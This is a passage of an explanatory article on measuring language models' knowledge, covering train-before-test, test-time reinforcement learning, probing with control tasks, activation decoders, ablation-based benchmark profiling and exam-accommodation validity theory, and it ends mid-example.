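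Their remedy was to fine-tune every model (train it further) on the same task before comparing scores, a method now called train-before-test. They tested 56 base models on MMLU, the exam benchmark, and on GSM8K. The training set for MMLU contained about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and the one for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems.

Before this training, models from after November 2023 did much better than older models that had used the same amount of computing power in their original training. Afterwards, almost none of the lead remained. The researchers found the same pattern when they turned two other tests into lettered multiple choice:

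| Test | Newer models' lead, in points | Difference after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, with letters | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, with letters | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The team also created such a lead by training copies of the older models on the tasks. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and training both groups on the task then removed the difference. Task training is therefore enough to produce a lead of that size, but most developers don't publish the data needed to tell whether it caused the newer models' lead.

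Newer models can still be better than older ones, because the comparison holds training computing power constant and many newer models used more of it. Newer models can also need less computing power to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar computing power in training but has almost nine times as many parameters.

Some abilities are called emergent because they seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Equal training also showed that much of the apparent jump in knowledge was a jump in the ability to handle the test. Without task training, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 training examples, scores began to rise at about the scale of Pythia 410M, which took roughly a twentieth of the computing power to train. The rise was also steadier, with a straight line relating scores to the logarithm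 of computing power explaining 95% of the variation between models, compared with 63% without task training.

### When tests rank models differently

If task familiarity distorts scores, it should also make tests disagree about which models are best. Researchers can measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

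Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Only A and B change places, so five of the six pairs keep the same order and one is reversed. Tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, both as released and after training each model separately for each benchmark. The training raised the average tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, this means two benchmarks would order a pair of models the same way 88% of the time instead of 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. It rose most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74.

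The average may slightly overstate the results. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which training gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. They also tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

The extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the new rankings. Before any task training, the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary texts from 2025, which none of them could have seen. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, probably because that training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

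Agreement between rankings still doesn't show that the tests measure what the models knew beforehand. After task training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. That factor rose with the computing power used in the original training, and it could be knowledge or the ability to learn quickly. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang's plain-language account of the work, describes the new question as "who learns this best, given the same starting point?" The answer is useful to someone choosing a model to train further, but a model can quickly learn a concept it didn't have before.

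### Training on the test's own questions without the answers

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, and the choice of data can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

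They propose a method that needs almost no labelled data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of a model's answers and adjusts the model to make them more likely. The method has two stages:

1. The researchers choose one question with a known answer. The model answers it 32 times, and the program rewards the correct attempts. Many repetitions teach the model what a finished answer should look like.
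2. The model then works through the test questions, but the program doesn't have the answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. If 18 attempts give 12, nine give 15 and five give something else, the program rewards the 18, whether or not 12 is right.

The researchers then score the model on the real answers. The second stage can make a model more consistent when it is usually right, but can reinforce an error when it is usually wrong. On MATH500, the choice of labelled question changed the final score by less than one point. On GSM8K, the whole process took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while conventional fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

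Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a base maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. According to the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After all the models had gone through both stages, the gap nearly disappeared. A version of Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern:

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, after training | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after training |
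|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned (Oat-Zero) | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |

Most of the change came from the base model improving, but the fine-tuned model's scores also fell. The published scores came from other researchers' experiments, so different prompts or answer limits may explain part of the original gap and part of this fall.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept a consistent advantage. Their developers had trained them on solutions written by a stronger model, a process called distillation. Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation improved their reasoning as well as their familiarity with the task. This exception shows that the method doesn't make all models score the same.

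The other main test used real clinical cases. Each model saw a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, along with diagnostic criteria, and had to say which of four diseases the patient had. Gemma 3 1B scored 21.9% before training, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 42.3% afterwards. MedGemma 4B, a version trained on medical data, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3 4B and 8B reached about the same accuracy as human doctors.

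Here the first stage used four labelled cases, one for each disease. These cases may have taught the models to choose among just four diagnoses, making an open question close to a forced choice. When the researchers skipped this stage with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the majority vote failed. The model answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25%. The experiment also gave models all the information at once, whereas a doctor has to decide which tests to order.

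### Did the training also teach the concept?

Train-before-test is meant to make d equal for all models, but it may also raise c, the chance that the concept is present. A model that passes after training on 600,000 maths problems may have learned some maths from them. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that an improved score alone doesn't show whether training made an existing behaviour more common or added one that was out of reach.

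Their mathematics shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and training penalizes moving away from the original model, with strength β. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β), which is about 148 when β = 0.2. A right answer that the model gave 1% of the time would then appear 60% of the time, while one it gave once in a million attempts would appear only 0.015% of the time.

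Testers can therefore ask the original model the same question many times before training it. If the right answer appears regularly, training may only have made that answer more common. But a model can also give the right answer by chance, especially when there are few possible answers.

Using very little training data sometimes gives a clearer result, because a single labelled problem cannot contain the answers to hundreds of others. Training very few parameters also leaves little room for storing new facts. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap.

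However, one example can teach a simple rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a learner considering several possible rules. If an example fits only one of them, the learner can discard the others. For the question "What is 2 + 2?", a model might consider "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" all reasonable answers, and one example shows which kind the tester wants. But if the target concept is itself a simple rule, such as matching a letter with the one two steps back, one example could teach it in the same way. A small amount of data therefore can't teach a large body of knowledge, but it could teach a rule that the model can express easily. The second stage of Wang and Heckel's method uses no correct answers, but it involves more than a small amount of training.

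Researchers can better avoid teaching models the knowledge being tested by training them on unrelated concepts. Before a chemistry test, for example, they could train models on history questions in the same format, so that any improvement could not come from chemistry facts in the training data. The MMLU experiment came close to this, because most of its training questions tested reading comprehension while MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects. Results from before the training also support the MMLU finding. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the text of MMLU's options by probability instead of asking for a letter, newer models had almost no lead. The GSM8K result has weaker support, since the training problems required the same kind of maths as the test, and some came from an expanded version of GSM8K's own training set.

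Unrelated training items can still teach general skills, such as ruling out unlikely options or checking a calculation, but they can also fail to bring out knowledge the model has. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed facts through a model's training and checked whether a fact the model could retrieve in one kind of task was also available in others by the time it should have been. This was true 72% of the time for multiple-choice questions, but only 32% for completing a sentence. Being good at a task in general evidently doesn't make every stored fact available in it.

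Researchers can also split the test questions, train on one half and score the other. Wang and Heckel did this with MATH500, with 250 problems in each half, and the models scored almost the same on both. This makes it unlikely that the models had merely overfitted to particular questions. But both halves test the same skills, so a model could learn a method from the first half and use it on the second. Dividing the questions by concept instead of at random would reduce this problem.

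Learning curves, which show how performance changes during training, offer another clue. Models usually learn a format quickly, while a new ability that has many parts takes longer. Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two, so Donoway and colleagues measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its training data:

excess description length = sum over examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

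Loss, measured here in bits, is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Suppose the losses on four successive examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the final loss on new examples is 0.5. Subtracting the final loss from each of the four and adding the results gives 2.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0, so the model has absorbed 3 bits. If the training labels are random, the total should be about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

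When training brings out an existing ability, most of the information should come from the first few examples. When it teaches an ability with many parts, the information gained per example can rise for a while, because the model needs to see most of the parts before it can handle new cases. Donoway and colleagues derive these patterns from simplified mathematical models, and *Bits That Count* reports distinct patterns for the two kinds of learning in language models. A new but easy concept could still produce the same quick improvement as one the model already had. The measure also depends on the training method and whether researchers count the whole response or only the answer.

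Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted a version of Olmo3 7B with random parameters, which starts with no knowledge. They could raise it to only 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the version already trained on ordinary text. The adaptation therefore couldn't supply the ability alone, but it could still have taught the trained version some maths, since that version already understood the language of the problems.

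### Scores after training and ordinary use

A score after task training applies to the changed model. Anyone who gives Gemma 3 1B the clinical cases without that training will be using the version that scored 21.9%, even if it already had the knowledge behind the higher score. Task training can also change how models rank, so the best model to train further may not be the best one to use immediately. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend task training alongside ordinary testing.

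The method is also hard to apply to many of the models people use most. Some companies don't readily allow outsiders to fine-tune their commercial models, and many newer benchmarks come without training data. Testers can still improve the instructions, add worked examples, and publish the scores with and without that help.

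## Reading knowledge from a model's internal states

Researchers can use a probe to look for knowledge in a model without training the model on a task, which would change what they want to measure. They record the model's internal states while it reads a text, then train a separate, much smaller classifier, the probe, to find a piece of information in those states. The model doesn't have to answer anything, so lacking the right word or format can't make it fail. But a probe trained on labelled examples may learn the concept from the labels instead of finding it in the model, and researchers need ways to check for this.

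### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The steps are:

1. Run many sentences of both kinds through the model and record its internal state at the last token of each.
2. Label each state "grammatical" or "ungrammatical".
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the states, without changing the model.
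4. Test the classifier on states from new sentences.

The usual classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

total = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the state (2, −1) gives a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the probe labels the sentence grammatical. The state (−1, 1) gives a total of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18, so the probe labels that sentence ungrammatical. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to fit the labels. Researchers often train one probe for each layer and use a separate set of examples to choose the best probe.

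Probing doesn't remove every auxiliary demand, because the model still has to read the text.

### Facts that models rank correctly but don't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to find out whether models know more facts than they express. They first needed a definition of knowledge that applied to both internal states and outputs, and researchers still have no agreed definition, as *Beyond Questions* (2026) points out. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact by how often a right answer scores higher than a plausible wrong one:

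K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K depends on how researchers score the answers. External scoring functions use only the model's token probabilities. The study tried three: an answer's total probability, its average probability per token, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal scoring function was a linear probe that used the model's internal state after a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer was right. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

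One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Total probability | Average per token | Called correct when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
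| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. By total probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. K depends only on the order, so it is 1 even though the probe gives "Volvo" a probability of only 0.08.

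The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which music label represents an artist. Each model answered each question 1,000 times with random sampling and once by always taking the most probable token. The researchers added the right answer if it hadn't appeared, and another model graded all the answers.

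They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They chose questions the model had answered correctly, because otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise whether the model knew the answer instead of which answer was right.

The probe gave a higher K than any external function for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50, for example. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Among the external functions, asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked best.

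For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% if the right answer must also have a probability below 1%.

The probe is less useful when the sampled answers don't include a correct one. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answers that the models had never produced, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

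The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external functions had no training. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the probe's familiarity with the task. A fairer comparison would also train the models to judge answers, or at least show them worked examples. The definition of hidden knowledge covers every possible external function, but the study tested only three.

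The probe may also have learned to prefer neatly written names. The right answers in its training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the researchers sampled the wrong ones at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. They kept the test facts out of the training set, so the probe couldn't have learned those.

### Whether the right context would bring out the answer

Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that knowledge seemingly accessible only through internal states may instead consist of stored facts that the model can recall in the right context. In their WikiProfile tests, models often completed a fact in its original paragraph but couldn't recall it when asked.

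Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, so all 1,000 samples came from the same context. If a paragraph about Volvo's buses led Gemma to write "Volvo Buses", an external measure could detect that knowledge, which would then no longer count as hidden. The two studies used different facts and models, so nobody knows how many of the missing answers would appear this way. Researchers could find out by giving the models a source passage for each fact, cut off just before the answer.

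Under both interpretations, the model has stored the fact. They differ on whether researchers need to examine its internal states to detect the fact, which matters most for commercial models because outsiders can't probe them.

### Whether the probe has learned the concept itself

A model's internal states may preserve all the words in its input. A powerful classifier, or probe, trained on those states with enough examples could then learn any task that someone could do from the words alone. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that memorises that "walk" is a verb. In that case, the model's states only identify the word, and the probe itself has learned the part of speech.

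To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The model can't have learned random labels from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real parts of speech minus its score on this control task.

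They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Simple probes are safer for this reason, but they can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

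Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made it easier to tell which word the probe was reading.

Random labels don't measure the probe's contribution exactly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, though other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that internal states can't help with random labels, because states that make each word easy to identify help a probe memorise the labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*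 (2026) accordingly treats low selectivity as a sign that researchers can't tell what the probe has used.

The best control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where in the reasoning a state came from. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so their predictions depended on more than position.

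When facts are independent of each other, a simpler control is to test the probe on facts that weren't in its training data. A probe trained on who makes other vehicles hasn't learned who makes the Volvo B58. This control doesn't work for a general rule such as subject-verb agreement, because a probe can learn the rule from some sentences and apply it to others.

### Testing probes on new concepts and other models

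For general rules, researchers can train a probe on some concepts and test it on others. If the probe still works, it can't have relied on the details of the concepts it was trained on. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried this with an even simpler method than a linear classifier. They averaged a model's states after right answers, subtracted the average after wrong answers, and scored new answers by how far their states lay in the resulting direction.

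With only 50 labelled questions, the method chose the right answer to 66.5% of school science questions for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44.4% for scoring answers by probability. Subtracting the state after a question with no answer, instead of the states after wrong answers, reduced accuracy to 27.6%. The resulting direction mostly captured whether the text contained an answer, so the two sets of texts should differ only in the feature under study.

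The direction from the science questions also worked on exam questions in related subjects, where it beat probability scoring by 6 to 20 points. It failed on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. A direction trained on TruthfulQA did well there but was almost at right angles to the science direction in two of the three models compared. The researchers conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness separately.

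Alternatively, each direction may partly capture how the right answers in a particular test are worded. TruthfulQA is especially vulnerable to this because the wording of its options often gives away the right answer. One listing of the paper gives its title as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so a different version may reach a more sceptical conclusion.

A probe that predicts a model's mistakes may also be detecting which questions are hard for any model. To check for this, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes trained on a model's own states with probes trained on another model's states. On factual questions where the models disagreed, probes trained on the model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematics. This suggests that the states contain some information specific to the model, but that probes can often predict errors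 without it. The finding doesn't directly contradict *Inside-Out*, because ranking several answers to one question requires more than knowing that the question is hard.

### Changing the internal states

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the state and observe the model's behaviour. For example, they can replace the state at "cats" in one sentence with the state at "cat" from another. If the model then gives "runs" a higher probability than "run", the state they changed affects its choice of verb. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere. In the experiments with matching shapes, strengthening the signal that a probe had read hardly changed the model's answers.

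*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports experiments that altered models' internal states as the models answered factual questions. The models produced right answers by almost the same internal process as wrong answers that came from a strong association, such as a company often mentioned with a product it doesn't make. The paper concludes that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. A probe trained to recognise right answers may therefore partly recognise familiar ones. Familiarity can't explain the Volvo example, where the probe ranked the much more probable "BMW" below both right answers, but it may explain other successes.

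An intervention can change a model's answer without showing what the model knows. For example, adding a strong enough signal for "Paris" to its internal states may make it answer "Paris" to almost any question, whether or not it knows the capital of France. The evidence is stronger if the intervention changes only the answers that depend on the targeted concept.

### Comparing grammar and meaning

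*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) combined probes with minimal pairs to compare what models know about form and meaning. One pair for form was "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", and one for meaning was "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". The researchers tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B with metalinguistic prompts, direct probability measurement, and linear probes that labelled each sentence acceptable or unacceptable.

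The probes scored highest and the prompts lowest. On syntax, probes averaged 97% and prompts 56.1%. All three methods scored higher on form than on meaning, and the probes could read form from earlier layers. The chat versions did better than the base versions when asked about form, but the two had similar probe scores. Chat training therefore seems to have improved the models' ability to answer questions about grammar more than their knowledge of it.

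He and colleagues also translated the meaning pairs into Chinese and German. The Llama models, which were trained on much less Chinese than English, did well on Chinese grammar but poorly on Chinese meaning. The researchers suggest that models need less data to learn form than to learn meaning.

They argue that probes could serve as the ground truth for a model's competence, but their control isn't strong enough to support this. They gave each sentence a random list of numbers in place of its internal state, trained the probe on those, and corrected the real score:

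corrected score = probe score × 2 × (1 − score with random numbers)

A probe score of 0.90 stays at 0.90 if a probe given random numbers scores 0.50, and falls to 0.72 if that probe scores 0.60. This adjustment lowers the score of a probe that succeeds by recognising particular sentences. But random numbers contain no information about words, so the control can't detect a probe that learns the grammar from the words in its training sentences.

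In ellipsis, a sentence leaves out words that the reader can infer. The researchers' probe succeeded on ellipsis even at the input stage, before the model had combined any words. They always took the state at the last token, and at the input stage that state contains only the token itself. The probe must have told the sentences apart by their last token, so its success doesn't show whether the model knows ellipsis. Testing the probes on grammatical features missing from their training would be a better control.

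The lower scores for meaning could also have more than one cause. An error in agreement may leave a similar trace in thousands of sentences, while judging the whisk sentence requires knowledge of whisks, so a probe has less of a common pattern to learn. But scores were also higher for form than for meaning with probability measurement and prompts, which don't depend on a trained classifier.

### Disabling abilities to audit a test

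Researchers can also use a model's internals to study what a test requires. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled the parameters that seemed most important for an ability and measured how much the model's test score fell. A large fall suggests that the test requires that ability, which may be an auxiliary demand if it isn't part of the target concept.

The researchers chose ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, factual knowledge and understanding the order of events, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each. They estimated a parameter's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error changes as the parameter changes. The size of the product approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were set to zero.

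They then set to zero the most important 1.024% of parameters in the components that process each token separately. When they also disabled attention parameters, which carry information between tokens, the models wrote incoherent text. With the narrower change, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote fluently but made errors. In one problem, a woman walked for 5 minutes in each of her 8 working hours, and the model calculated that she walked 12,000 minutes in five days instead of 200.

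The Ability Impact Score expresses the loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing earns 20%. A fall to 73.5% would give an impact of 3.6/57.1, or 0.063. These are some of the model's results on three other tests:

| Disabled ability | GSM8K (maths) | LogiQA (logic) | MBPP (programming) |
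|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.109 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.112 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.092 |
| Order of events | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.122 |
| Everyday causes and effects | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.122 |

Scores on LogiQA, a logic benchmark, depended more on understanding the order of events and everyday causes than on deduction. Someone using it to test deduction could remove dates and everyday scenarios from the questions and see whether scores rise. On GSM8K, disabling factual knowledge hurt performance more than disabling quantitative reasoning, so a wrong answer may not be due to faulty arithmetic.

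Kim and colleagues asked ten people to match a sample of the questions to the abilities, and the participants chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time. The questions therefore seem to test roughly the intended abilities, but it is less clear that the parameters belong to separate abilities. On MBPP, disabling the parameters linked to any one of the ten abilities had an impact between 0.092 and 0.132. The researchers conclude that programming needs many skills, but the same pattern would appear if losing any important parameters harmed programming. Disabling an equal number of random parameters would provide a baseline, but the researchers report no such test. The questions for every ability also had four options, so some of the parameters may instead help models answer multiple-choice questions.

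The published figures are also inconsistent. Disabling the ability to recall details from a passage lowered accuracy on a set of open factual questions from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an impact of 0.33 for this drop, but the table of impacts lists 0.09. The profiles are therefore better for suggesting which demands to remove from a test than for measuring how much each one matters.

### Decoders that describe internal states in words

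A probe can only look for a concept that the researcher has chosen and labelled. Some researchers instead use a second language model, called a decoder, to describe a model's internal states in words or answer questions about them. However, the decoder may draw on its own knowledge. If the internal states indicate that the first model's input is about France, the decoder can name the capital whether or not the first model knows it.

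*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods for decoding a model's internal states on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the model under study and the decoder, the better method was right 64% of the time. The same model also scored 64% when it saw only the original text, without the internal states, so these questions couldn't show that the decoder had read any knowledge from the states.

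The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The model learned these facts, but the decoders, which had not, got none of them right. In another version, the researchers used ordinary attributes but shuffled them among the people before training, so that names no longer hinted at a person's country or favourite food. The decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned, so the decoders were evidently guessing from the names.

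In the reverse experiment, the decoder learned about the invented people but the model under study didn't. The decoder still gave the right attributes 12–50% of the time, depending on the attribute and the method. Some of these answers were right by chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and one method allowed many attempts. But a researcher who trusted the decoder would have credited the model with knowledge it didn't have.

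Newer decoders add a check on their descriptions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder as a pair of models, one that puts an internal state into words and another that tries to reconstruct the state from those words. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state, but it can still contain invented details. Claims about the general theme are supported more often than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once.

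Decoders can also miss information. Activation oracles are decoders trained to answer questions about internal states, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in a state from an oracle's ability to put it into words. An oracle therefore has auxiliary demands of its own, which a forced choice can reduce. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested four oracles on models trained to hold a secret word that they never wrote. All four oracles identified the word more accurately when they scored a list of candidates than when they had to produce it. Scoring candidates requires researchers to list the possible answers in advance, and an oracle can still favour a candidate because of its own knowledge.

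## Checking that an easier test does not give the answer away

A model may score higher on an easier test because the test removes an auxiliary demand or because it gives the answer away, and testers can't tell which from the new score alone. Schools face the same problem when they decide whether a student may have extra time, a reader or a calculator in an exam. Research on those decisions provides a rule that testers can adapt to language models, and evidence of where the rule fails.

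### Two threats to validity

Psychologists call the knowledge or trait that a test should measure its construct. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to a test's validity: construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something other than the construct, and construct under-representation, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct.

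Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. A history exam written in difficult prose lowers the scores of poor readers who know their history. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty, and it is the effect of an auxiliary demand. Construct-irrelevant easiness, which includes many giveaways, raises scores, for example because the format contains clues or because some test-takers already know the passage.

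Under-representation is harder to notice because the test may contain no clues. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has the concept of a prime number, and replaces questions about large numbers with questions about numbers below ten. This removes the long calculations, but a model that has only memorised 2, 3, 5 and 7 now gets full marks. In the earlier formula, a clue raises g, the guessing rate, whereas under-representation changes what c refers to, so a high c no longer means the model has the target concept.

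Messick warns that people can disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that some American teachers call "mathematical power". Testers therefore need to define what they want to measure before they make the test easier.

Many developers of language-model tests don't check their tests well. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

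The review recommends testing unrelated skills separately and allowing retries to distinguish trouble with the format from trouble with the task. For the maths problems in GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 8 × 5 × 5, and leaving the calculation to the scoring program. This would be fair in a test of mathematical reasoning, but not in a test of arithmetic, because the program would do the arithmetic for the model.

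### What exam accommodations show

*Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Lovett, 2023) divides the skills needed for an exam into target skills, which the exam should measure, and access skills, which students need to meet its auxiliary demands. Accommodations should make up for weak access skills but not weak target skills. For example, a student with poor sight may need someone to read out a history exam.

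One way to check an accommodation is to give it to students who don't need it. According to the interaction hypothesis, a fair accommodation raises the scores of students who face the obstacle it is meant to remove and leaves other students' scores unchanged. If everyone's scores rise, the accommodation may simply make the exam easier.

The evidence for this strict rule is mixed. In *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, Sireci, Li and Scarpati summarised 14 experimental papers on students with disabilities. Six supported the rule, two partly supported it and six did not. Of the last six, only two reported gains for students both with and without disabilities, and the other four found no real gain for students with disabilities. Based on the wider literature, Sireci and colleagues proposed a weaker rule, under which students with the obstacle should gain more but others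 may also gain. If other students benefit from extra time, for example, the normal time limit may be too strict for everyone.

Even the weaker rule has exceptions. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Disabled students often gained more from extra time than other students, but in some experiments the other students gained more. In several of these, the researchers had set such tight limits that even the extended time was too short for everyone. In others, the weaker students may not have known enough to use the extra time. Neither group gained much when the original limit was generous.

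A narrower gap between two groups can also be misleading. In one maths test that Sireci and colleagues describe, simpler English narrowed the gap between fluent students and those still learning English, but only because the fluent students scored worse while the learners did not do much better.

The rule also can't establish which skill is the target. A calculator might help students who are bad at arithmetic far more than those who are good at it, so it could pass the check even in an exam meant to test arithmetic. In *Testing Adaptations*, Dembitzer and Kettler (2018) therefore recommend analysing the construct before relying on any comparison of gains.

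### Comparing a real concept with an invented one

With language models, researchers can compare concepts instead of groups of students. They give a model the original test and an easier one on a real concept, then do the same with a matched concept they invented. Removing an obstacle should help only if the model already knows the concept, so it should not help with the invented one. A clue or explanation that supplies the answer should help with the invented concept too.

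Suppose the scores are:

| Concept | Original test | Easier test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
| Invented | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
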